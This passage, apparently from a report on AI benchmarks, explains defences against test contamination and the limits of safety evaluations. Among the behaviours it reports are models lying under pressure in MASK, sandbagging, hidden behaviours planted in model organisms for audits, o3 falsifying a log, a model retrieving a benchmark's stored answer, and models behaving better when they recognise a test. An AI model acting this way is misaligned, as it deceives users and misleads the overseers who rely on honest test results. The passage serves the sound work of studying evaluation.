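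Outsiders can't rerun FrontierMath. They can read the 12 public problems, the full records of models' attempts at them, the prompt and a log of changes. The log matters because Epoch, which holds the test, can change it for everyone at once. In November 2025, for example, Epoch raised models' token limit tenfold and reran only some recent models. Readers also have to trust that Epoch is independent. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch states that it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result.

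A secret set can be used many times, with no fixed limit. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted well over 100 runs of FrontierMath, including 32 of GPT-5 and 16 that OpenAI carried out and Epoch graded. Under the worst-case formula for models chosen in advance, going from one run to 120 on 290 problems raises the possible error from 8 points to 12. That is a modest increase for so many runs, but it assumes that developers don't use the scores to tune their next model. The custodian can limit such tuning by publishing only the total score, but then outsiders can't compare two models problem by problem.

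A secret set also stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

### New questions every month

If the questions are newer than a model's training data, the model can't have trained on them. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming exercises from competition websites and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on exercises published after its training data ended. DeepSeek's models did much worse on exercises that LeetCode had published since September 2023 than on older ones, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older ones. LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent competitions, papers and news articles, and the plan was to replace about a sixth of its questions every month.

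Developers also renew tests privately. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen the old software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, a security test, so it built an internal version with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison unless OpenAI releases the tasks.

New questions can still be based on old ideas, and they stay new only until developers collect the next model's training data. The main drawback is that scores from different months come from different tests. If the average score falls from March to September, the models may be worse or the questions may be harder.

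#### Linking two versions

The makers can separate these explanations by keeping some questions in both versions. Exam boards call them *anchor items*.

Suppose the March test has 200 questions and model A scores 70%, both on the whole test and on the 50 questions the makers keep as anchors. The September test consists of those 50 anchors and 150 new questions. A newer model B gets 40 of the anchors right (80%) and 90 of the new questions (60%), for a total of 65%. B's total is five points lower than A's, but B scores ten points higher on the anchors, which are the only questions both models answered. The September total is lower because the new questions are harder.

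The anchors also make it possible to convert scores. The odds of a right answer are $p/(1-p)$, so B's odds are $0.8/0.2=4$ on the anchors and $0.6/0.4=1.5$ on the new questions. The odds are therefore $4/1.5$, or about 2.7, times as high on the March questions. Now suppose a third model C takes only the new questions and scores 75%, which is odds of 3. Its estimated odds on the March questions are

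$$3\times\frac{4}{1.5}=8,$$

or a score of $8/9$, about 89%.

This calculation assumes that the change in difficulty multiplies every model's odds by the same amount. Item response theory predicts roughly this if questions differ only in difficulty, but the assumption fails if the new questions are about a subject that C knows well. The link also has its own margin of error. With one model and 50 anchors, C's converted score could be from about 79% to 95%, before counting the error in its score of 75%. Running more models on both groups of questions would narrow the range.

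Leaked anchors bias the link. The anchors are the oldest questions in the test, so newer models are the most likely to have seen them. If B would have scored only 70% on the anchors without a leak, the correct ratio is about 1.6 and C's converted score is 82%. The leak makes the new questions look harder than they are, which inflates the converted score of every model tested on them, including those that never saw an anchor. The makers can prevent this by keeping the anchors secret, but then someone has to hold them, which raises all the problems of custody.

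Errors also build up over time. If a sixth of the questions change each month, two tests half a year apart share no questions and can only be compared through a chain of month-to-month comparisons. A simpler solution is to run the old models again on the new questions, which works only as long as their developers still offer them.

### Questions made to order

A program can produce as many new questions as an evaluator wants. The simplest method uses a template. For example, the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks becomes a text with blanks for the name, the number of eggs laid ($x$), eaten ($y$) and baked ($z$), and the price per egg ($p$). The answer is $(x-y-z)\times p$. The program fills the blanks at random, checks that $x$ is larger than $y+z$, and calculates the answer. With 24 eggs laid, 5 eaten, 7 baked and a price of 3 dollars, the answer is 36. Nobody has to solve the new questions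 by hand, and the stored answers are correct as long as the template is correct.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions. Many models scored lower on average on these versions than on the original questions. Scores also varied from test to test, and Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst.

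Chance could account for at least part of that spread. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would, on average, have a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such tests. The lower average is better evidence that the models had benefited from the familiar wording, although the original questions make up only one test of 100 items, so their score also has a margin of error of several points.

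The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic also require only 100 different solution methods, one for each template. A model that has learned to subtract twice and multiply will solve every version of the duck problem. Because the 50 versions of a template are so closely related, producing more of them adds little evidence for a claim about school arithmetic in general.

#### From a textbook chapter to a question

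Language models can now write less uniform questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that produces multiple-choice questions from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro summarises a chapter, builds a *solution graph* (a chain of steps in which each result follows from earlier ones by some rule in the chapter), and then writes a question that the graph solves. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, the stored answer and the wrong options, and sends faulty questions back for repair.

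Generating the solution before the question makes checking easier, because the second model only has to verify an argument, not find one. FLAME produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for 515 dollars. Human checking took far more effort. Two experts, one for each field, spent 118 hours on a sample, about 24 minutes per question. In the random part of the sample, they found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine learning questions, 0 of 80 on corporate finance and 0 of 22 on personal finance.

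Islam and colleagues compare these rates with published estimates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for the general-knowledge test MMLU. The samples for single subjects are too small to support this comparison, since finding no errors in 22 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Across all subjects, 3 errors in 202 questions put the rate below about 4%, so the overall comparison holds if the experts caught the errors.

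Islam and colleagues also tested whether models already knew the questions. They hid one of the wrong options and asked three models to restore it. The models succeeded less often than on older benchmarks but still restored some options, which they can't have memorised because the questions were newly written. Islam and colleagues suspect that some questions follow a pattern that lets a model guess the next option. If so, a model that recognises the pattern might also rule out wrong options without knowing the subject.

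Gemini and Claude wrote and checked the questions, and both were also among the 12 models that took the test. Questions they agree on may favor them, and the pipeline may have discarded good questions that both got wrong. Repeating the test with a different pair of generators would show how much this affects the results.

Anyone with a template test's program and its *seed*, the number that starts the random draws, can recreate the same questions. A system like FLAME depends on hosted models that may change, so its makers have to store the questions, and once they publish them the set can leak like any other. A newly generated set avoids the leak but may be harder or easier than the last, so its scores must be linked to the earlier ones before the two can be compared.

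### Problems that nobody has solved

An answer can't leak if nobody has found it yet. For some unsolved problems, a program can still check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's earlier benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for a particular object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists such a computational check as a condition for including a problem.

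Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain why the approach is limited. Most open problems require a general proof rather than an object. When a problem does ask for an object, that object may not exist, which makes the task impossible. Epoch estimates that this is true of 10 to 40% of the problems. Each problem also needs its own checking program, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs wouldn't have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

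FrontierMath Erdős uses formal proofs instead. It has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and difficult. Each is written in the formal language Lean, and the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. The benchmark has no answer key because its makers don't know which conjectures are true, but they can check any proof a model gives.

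The checking program, Comparator, accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stored statement, using only Lean's standard axioms. It runs on a separate system from the model and rebuilds the whole proof from scratch. This blocks the obvious exploits, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The remaining weak point is the Lean statement itself. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements. Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that some may contain errors.

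In the first results, from 1 September 2026, five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, but GPT-6 Astra solved those two consistently. Counting the benchmark run and some additional attempts, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four.

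The score depends heavily on the budget. In the benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture, a question about sums of whole numbers that Erdős first asked in 1931. Epoch didn't count this result because it had underestimated the model's prices and the attempt cost 405 dollars. With larger budgets and several tries, the model solved five of the 68, for a total of more than 220,000 dollars.

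A model can have the mathematical idea and still fail, because it also has to write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the ordinary proof could cite.

#### Each problem works once

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 solutions are not a score for any model, because the number of attempts and their budgets are unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark to replace this kind of evidence, in which companies announce their successes but not their failures.

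A published proof can enter the training data of later models, and the problem then no longer tests whether those models can discover a proof. It still tests this for models whose training ended before the proof was published. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the Open Problems, three other models also solved it in Epoch's harness. None of the models tested on the Erdős problems by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when none of the problems had been solved.

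For newer models, Epoch plans to drop the problems solved before those models' training ended and compare all models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair but makes the test harder, because the problems solved first are likely to be the easiest. A future model that could solve 20 of the original 68 problems unaided, including all 17 that others have solved, would score 29% on the full set but 6% on the remaining 51. GPT-6 Astra's two successes are both among the 17, so its first-run score on the remaining problems is zero, as it is for the other four models.

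### The defences side by side

| Defence | Failure stopped | Failure left open | Loss of repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Accidental training on marked files | Copies without the code; developers who don't filter; tuning to the test | None |
| Encrypted file | Accidental collection from the web | Deliberate decryption by people or agents; tuning to the test | None |
| Held-out set | Training on the items, and unlimited private tuning, by anyone without access | Access for a funder or host; solutions in older literature; errors that outsiders can't see | Only the custodian, and those it admits, can rerun the test |
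| Renewed set | Training on items newer than the training data | Old ideas in new questions; leaked anchors | Scores from different versions need linking, which adds error |
| Generated items | Memorised wording and answers | Familiar patterns; mistakes by the generator | None if the makers store the items or the seed; otherwise each set needs linking |
| Open problems with a checker | Recall of a published solution; wrong stored answers | Misstated problems; ideas that the model can't formalise | Each solved problem drops out for later models |

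## What a known answer can mean for safety-relevant behaviour

GSM8K can store "18" as the answer to its question about Janet's income because the answer is the same whichever model takes the test. Whether a model would deceive a user, or help someone make a weapon, is a fact about that model which the test is meant to discover, so it can't be stored in advance. It also varies with the circumstances. Solving a hard problem once shows that a model is able to, but a model that tells the truth once may still lie when the truth gets in the way of its task. A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do when free to choose, as opposed to what it is able to do.

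Safety benchmarks store the answer to a question other than how the model would behave. That answer can be a scientific fact, someone's judgement of what is harmful, the model's own reply to a neutral question, or a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into the model. All of these allow repeatable scoring, but someone still has to argue that the score indicates how the model would behave.

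### Facts about dangerous subjects

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, with the same kind of ground truth as GPQA. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practice, with questions about problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses. Both measure whether a model knows things that could help someone cause harm, but not whether the model would give that help, or whether a person could do the work with it, which takes trials with people to measure.

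A high score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but a low score has several possible explanations. The model may not know the answers, or its developer may have trained the knowledge out of it. The model may refuse to discuss the subject, though a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around safety training) might still bring the knowledge out. Or it may be choosing wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is harmless has to rule out both refusal and sandbagging as explanations.

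### Judgements of what is harmful

Other tests give the model requests that the test makers have labelled harmful or harmless. A grader, often another language model, decides whether the model refused each one. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A badly chosen formula can reward the same trick. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The answer key labels 52.7% of them unsafe, and the headline score is F1. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and a share $\pi=0.527$ of its warnings are correct, so it scores

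$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=0.690.$$

Five of the 21 models tested scored less than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Always giving the same answer scores only 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and scores them on how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that Wang, Han and colleagues compared on three benchmarks. The score doesn't show how much of that result was due to refusal and how much to incompetence.

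Labels can also be wrong, or matters of opinion. Each entry in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains two possible replies to a conversation and a person's choice of the more helpful or harmless one. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the dataset's 8,552 test pairs in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They measured how a language model's confidence in the human choice changed after it saw similar labelled pairs, and flagged the 450 most extreme cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 wrong labels.

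Some of these labels are plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is all right to drive. The human label marks a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test as better than one that advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call a taxi.

Many of the other cases are less clear. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same comparisons. Any two of the three judges agreed on 60 to 68% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the 118 errors that at least two judges confirmed, all three confirmed only 38. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. Their instructions also gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline to apply. This ranking is defensible, but it is a value judgement, and the opposite ranking could have produced a different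 list of errors.

No person rechecked the 191 labels. Three further models disagreed with the human choice on 73 to 83% of them, compared with about 37% of the whole test, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models may simply share opinions. Physicists can settle a disputed exam question by redoing the derivation, but the ground truth in HH-RLHF is that someone preferred one reply, so the number of errors depends on who reviews the choice. Gemini flagged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs as mislabelled, which would mean nearly 1,600 wrong labels in the whole test. Counting only the errors on which all three judges agree would give far fewer.

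### The model's own belief as the answer key

A model that says something false may be lying or mistaken, so a list of true statements isn't enough to test honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates the two by comparing what a model states with what it believes. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true.

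MASK, which comes from CAIS and Scale AI, has 1,500 examples, 500 of them held out. Each is built around a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The harness sends a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass. It also asks about the fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer.
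2. A judge model turns each reply into a position on the proposition, or records that the reply takes no position. If the neutral replies are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
3. A program compares the statement with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the stored truth to score accuracy.

For the poverty example, the possible results are:

| Belief, from the neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
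|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |

In the last row, the model's statement is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's own belief. The honesty score compares the statement with that belief, which the harness collects separately from each model, so a mistake in the stored answers would distort only the accuracy score.

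*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure. Two lead the model to deny a well-known fact or to stand by an earlier falsehood. Three others ask it to invent statistics, continue a false draft or produce disinformation. In the sixth, private instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so there is no need to ask the model what it believes.

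The published scores are from early 2025 and cover models that developers have since replaced. Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The scoring could account for part of that second correlation, because an example can't count as a lie unless the model has a consistent belief, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each contradict half of their beliefs, but one has a belief on 60% of the examples and the other on 90%. Their lie rates will be 30% and 45%, even though they lie equally often when they have a belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues removed this effect in another analysis by leaving out the examples without a belief. Evasion affects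 the main score in a similar way, since a model that evaded every question asked under pressure would count as perfectly honest.

Two checks suggest that MASK mostly detects what it is meant to. The automated results agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a 150-example sample. When GPT-4o got a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure to lie, its answer about whether it had lied matched the automated result 83.6% of the time.

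Intent is harder to establish, and MASK doesn't measure it. It uses prompts in which a false reply could plausibly mislead somebody, and assumes the intent from the situation. A false press statement would mislead its readers even if we regard the model that drafted it on instructions as playing a part, like an actor or a ghostwriter, so the score is useful to anyone worried about that outcome. The score doesn't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because the prompts are designed to provoke lies.

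### Behaviours that researchers planted

Researchers can be most certain about a model's hidden behaviour if they put it there. They train a trait into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the trait is. The trait then serves as ground truth for scoring the auditors' verdict, rather than the model. A model trained this way is called a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals used in biology.

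In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim of pleasing the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found this aim. But a team can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so they were then trained not to, again in two ways. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

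The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if a judge model finds the planted behaviour among the guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses a second model to write varied openings, has the audited model continue them as plain text, and gives the auditor the results. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped less. One that steered the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

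How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training.

AuditBench's answer key omits the quirks Llama had before anyone trained it further, so an auditor who reports one of those gets no credit. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none. That matters for real audits, where the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

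#### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

The larger doubt is whether success on planted traits carries over to traits that arise unplanned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planting a trait leaves traces in a model's activations. They ran a model on random web text before and after the extra training and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, it often revealed the subject of the training. For a model taught false facts about baking cakes, it yielded "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to cakes. An auditing agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data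 removed most of the trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some training methods still left the quirk much easier to find than others with four interpretability tools. The quirk was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an unplanned trait would arise. It was harder still to find in most models that had learned it from another model's conversations.

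These results suggest that planted traits are too easy to find, but planting can also make traits harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, and they had become worse at conversation. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained them with a gentler method, the models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that turns activations into words. So no fixed correction would convert a success rate on AuditBench into one for natural traits.

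Some questions can only be given a known answer by planting a trait in a model. For example, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it classifies a prompt as a test, so each prompt gets its own label.

### Safety scores that follow ability

A safety test may have a clear answer key and still measure mostly general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked the safety benchmarks of the time for this problem. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests into a single ability score, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety score. In the selection below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

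| Benchmark | What a high score is taken to mean | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
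| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.82. Ren, Basart and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing" and want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general ability.

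In the table, scores rise with ability on the tests of knowledge but not on the tests of propensity. Knowledge of which acts people consider wrong is part of knowledge about the world, and a model that has it may still perform those acts. Ren, Basart and colleagues mention this pattern but warn against using it in place of measurement.

A safety benchmark may correlate highly with general ability because it measures only ability, or because it measures a real safety property that improves as models become more capable. For example, a model that understands instructions better will cause fewer accidents, so a good test of accidents should correlate with ability. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. In either case, the score is little evidence that a developer did any work on safety beyond making the model more capable.

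Correlations across a few dozen models are also imprecise. With 26 models and no true relation, a rank correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$, so values between −0.4 and 0.4 could easily arise by chance. With seven models, the standard error is 0.41.

In a later study, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge. This looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

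They also tested the link with ability, as measured by knowledge tests, in up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The result depended on the scoring formula. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but 0.16 for the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless. That last correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models.

The relationship between ability and safety scores also depended on the behaviour and the set of models. In invented scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. When newer models were added, the correlation across 40 models was −0.16, though the difference could be due to chance. The general warning from 2024 has held up, since some safety scores do follow ability closely, but evaluators shouldn't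 assume that a benchmark's old correlation holds for new models.

Tests correlated most strongly when they measured nearly the same thing. AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and their correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjustment for knowledge (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Neither predicted much about blackmail, so a single "safety score" would hide differences that matter to a buyer.

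### Behaviour that is rare

Many of the tests above measure behaviour that is common under the test's conditions, such as lies in a quarter or more of MASK's examples. The most serious failures may be much rarer. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the trials are independent, and an evaluator sees no failures in $n$ of them. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

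$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model shows no failures in n trials, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The AgentHarm test that Wang, Han and colleagues used has 44 harmful behaviours. A model that completed no part of any of them could still complete some part of as many as 6.6% of further tasks of that kind.

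Failure rates too low for a test to detect may matter a great deal in use. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations will show no failures in a test of 1,000 conversations about 90% of the time. On a service with ten million conversations a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

Even the bound of $3/n$ is too low if the trials aren't independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 50 scenarios may provide little more information than the 50 scenarios alone, just as DROP questions that share a passage provide less information than the same number of independent questions. The trials also have to resemble actual use. People trying to get past a model's safeguards don't choose their prompts at random, and the bound will also be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

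A second problem is that the grader's false alarms can outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare, as cheating can be. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 cases, a million cases will include about 100 real ones. A grader that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent cases will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its flags will be wrong. A grader that is good enough for MASK, where lies are common, can therefore be useless for monitoring a deployed model.

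A second reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms would reduce them to about 100, so half of the remaining flags would be real. This works only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful when both are language models with similar training.

Evaluators can measure how many real cases a grader catches by planting some for it to find. Its false-alarm rate is harder to measure. By the same rule of three, showing that this rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases known to be innocent, none of which the grader flags. For a behaviour such as deception, people would first have to agree on which cases are innocent.

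## Models that recognise a test

When Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from BrowseComp, it used the discovery to find the stored answer. In a safety test, a model that recognises the test can simply behave well. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, therefore threatens safety tests more than ability tests. Noticing that someone will grade a proof doesn't help a model find the proof, but almost any model can refuse a harmful request or leave a log file alone. ("Recognise" and "suspect" describe a model's outputs and internal signals here, and imply nothing about experience.)

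Suppose a model takes a share $a$ of test episodes to be a test and acts unsafely in a share $v$ of those, but in a share $u$ of the episodes it takes to be real. The test will measure an unsafe rate of

$$av+(1-a)u.$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in a proportion $a=80\%$ of test cases, and misbehaves in $v=1\%$ of those cases and $u=10\%$ of the rest. The test gives a rate of 2.8%, and repeating it would give about the same result. If the model hardly ever suspects a test in real use, its rate there is about $u$, or 10%, so the test understates it by $a(u-v)$, or 7.2 percentage points. If $v$ is larger than $u$, because the model does things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

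Models seem to suspect a test only rarely in real use, at least in what they write. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports reasoning about graders or hidden oversight in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in sampled public traffic. Such reasoning was far more common in safety tests. The share of runs in which the o3 model wrote that it might be in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6% as OpenAI trained it to be more capable, although the training included no safety tests.

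### How researchers measure recognition

The most common way to detect test recognition is to have a second model search the first one's reasoning and replies for unprompted mentions of a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late training checkpoint and the released model, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to leave the reasoning unwritten.

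Evaluators can also ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. Needham and colleagues did this in an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, it found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones well above chance. But the question itself raises the possibility of a test, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model suspected one while it was working. Models also give false alarms. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts for realism and sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

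A third method gives a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asks it to pick out the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model mistakes the test transcript for the real one, so 50% means that it can't tell them apart. Because the model has to choose one, a tendency to call everything a test doesn't affect the result. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that the win rate was higher when the test transcript came second, by 30 to 43 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Randomising the order stops this from favouring either transcript, but choices based on position are then right about half the time, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. The method also measures how well a model can detect a test when it has a real transcript for comparison, which it doesn't have during a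 task.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone tracking only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less likely to recognise a test.

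Some researchers look for recognition in a model's activations instead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a *probe*, a direction in the activations that separates prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" from prompts that mention an AI evaluator. In all six open models they studied, the probe also separated real chats from questions in the honesty benchmark MASK, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found such a signal in 15 open models and reported that it grows with model size.

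The probe scores in Heidari and colleagues' study barely agreed with what the models wrote. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than for a random direction. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning it, or the probe may pick up something else that distinguishes MASK questions from chats, such as their style. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of recognition, which also left little variation for any probe to match.

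### Realistic surroundings, suspicious tasks

A model may suspect a test because the task is unusual or because its surroundings look fake, for example when a tool returns implausible output. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes while testing whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The tests ran on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the tool outputs that the tested model sees. To make the simulation more convincing, the researchers copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

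For comparison, the researchers took tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, summarised them and reran them in the simulation, so that only the surroundings differed. When given a real and a simulated session, most of the models did worse than guessing at identifying the simulated one. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

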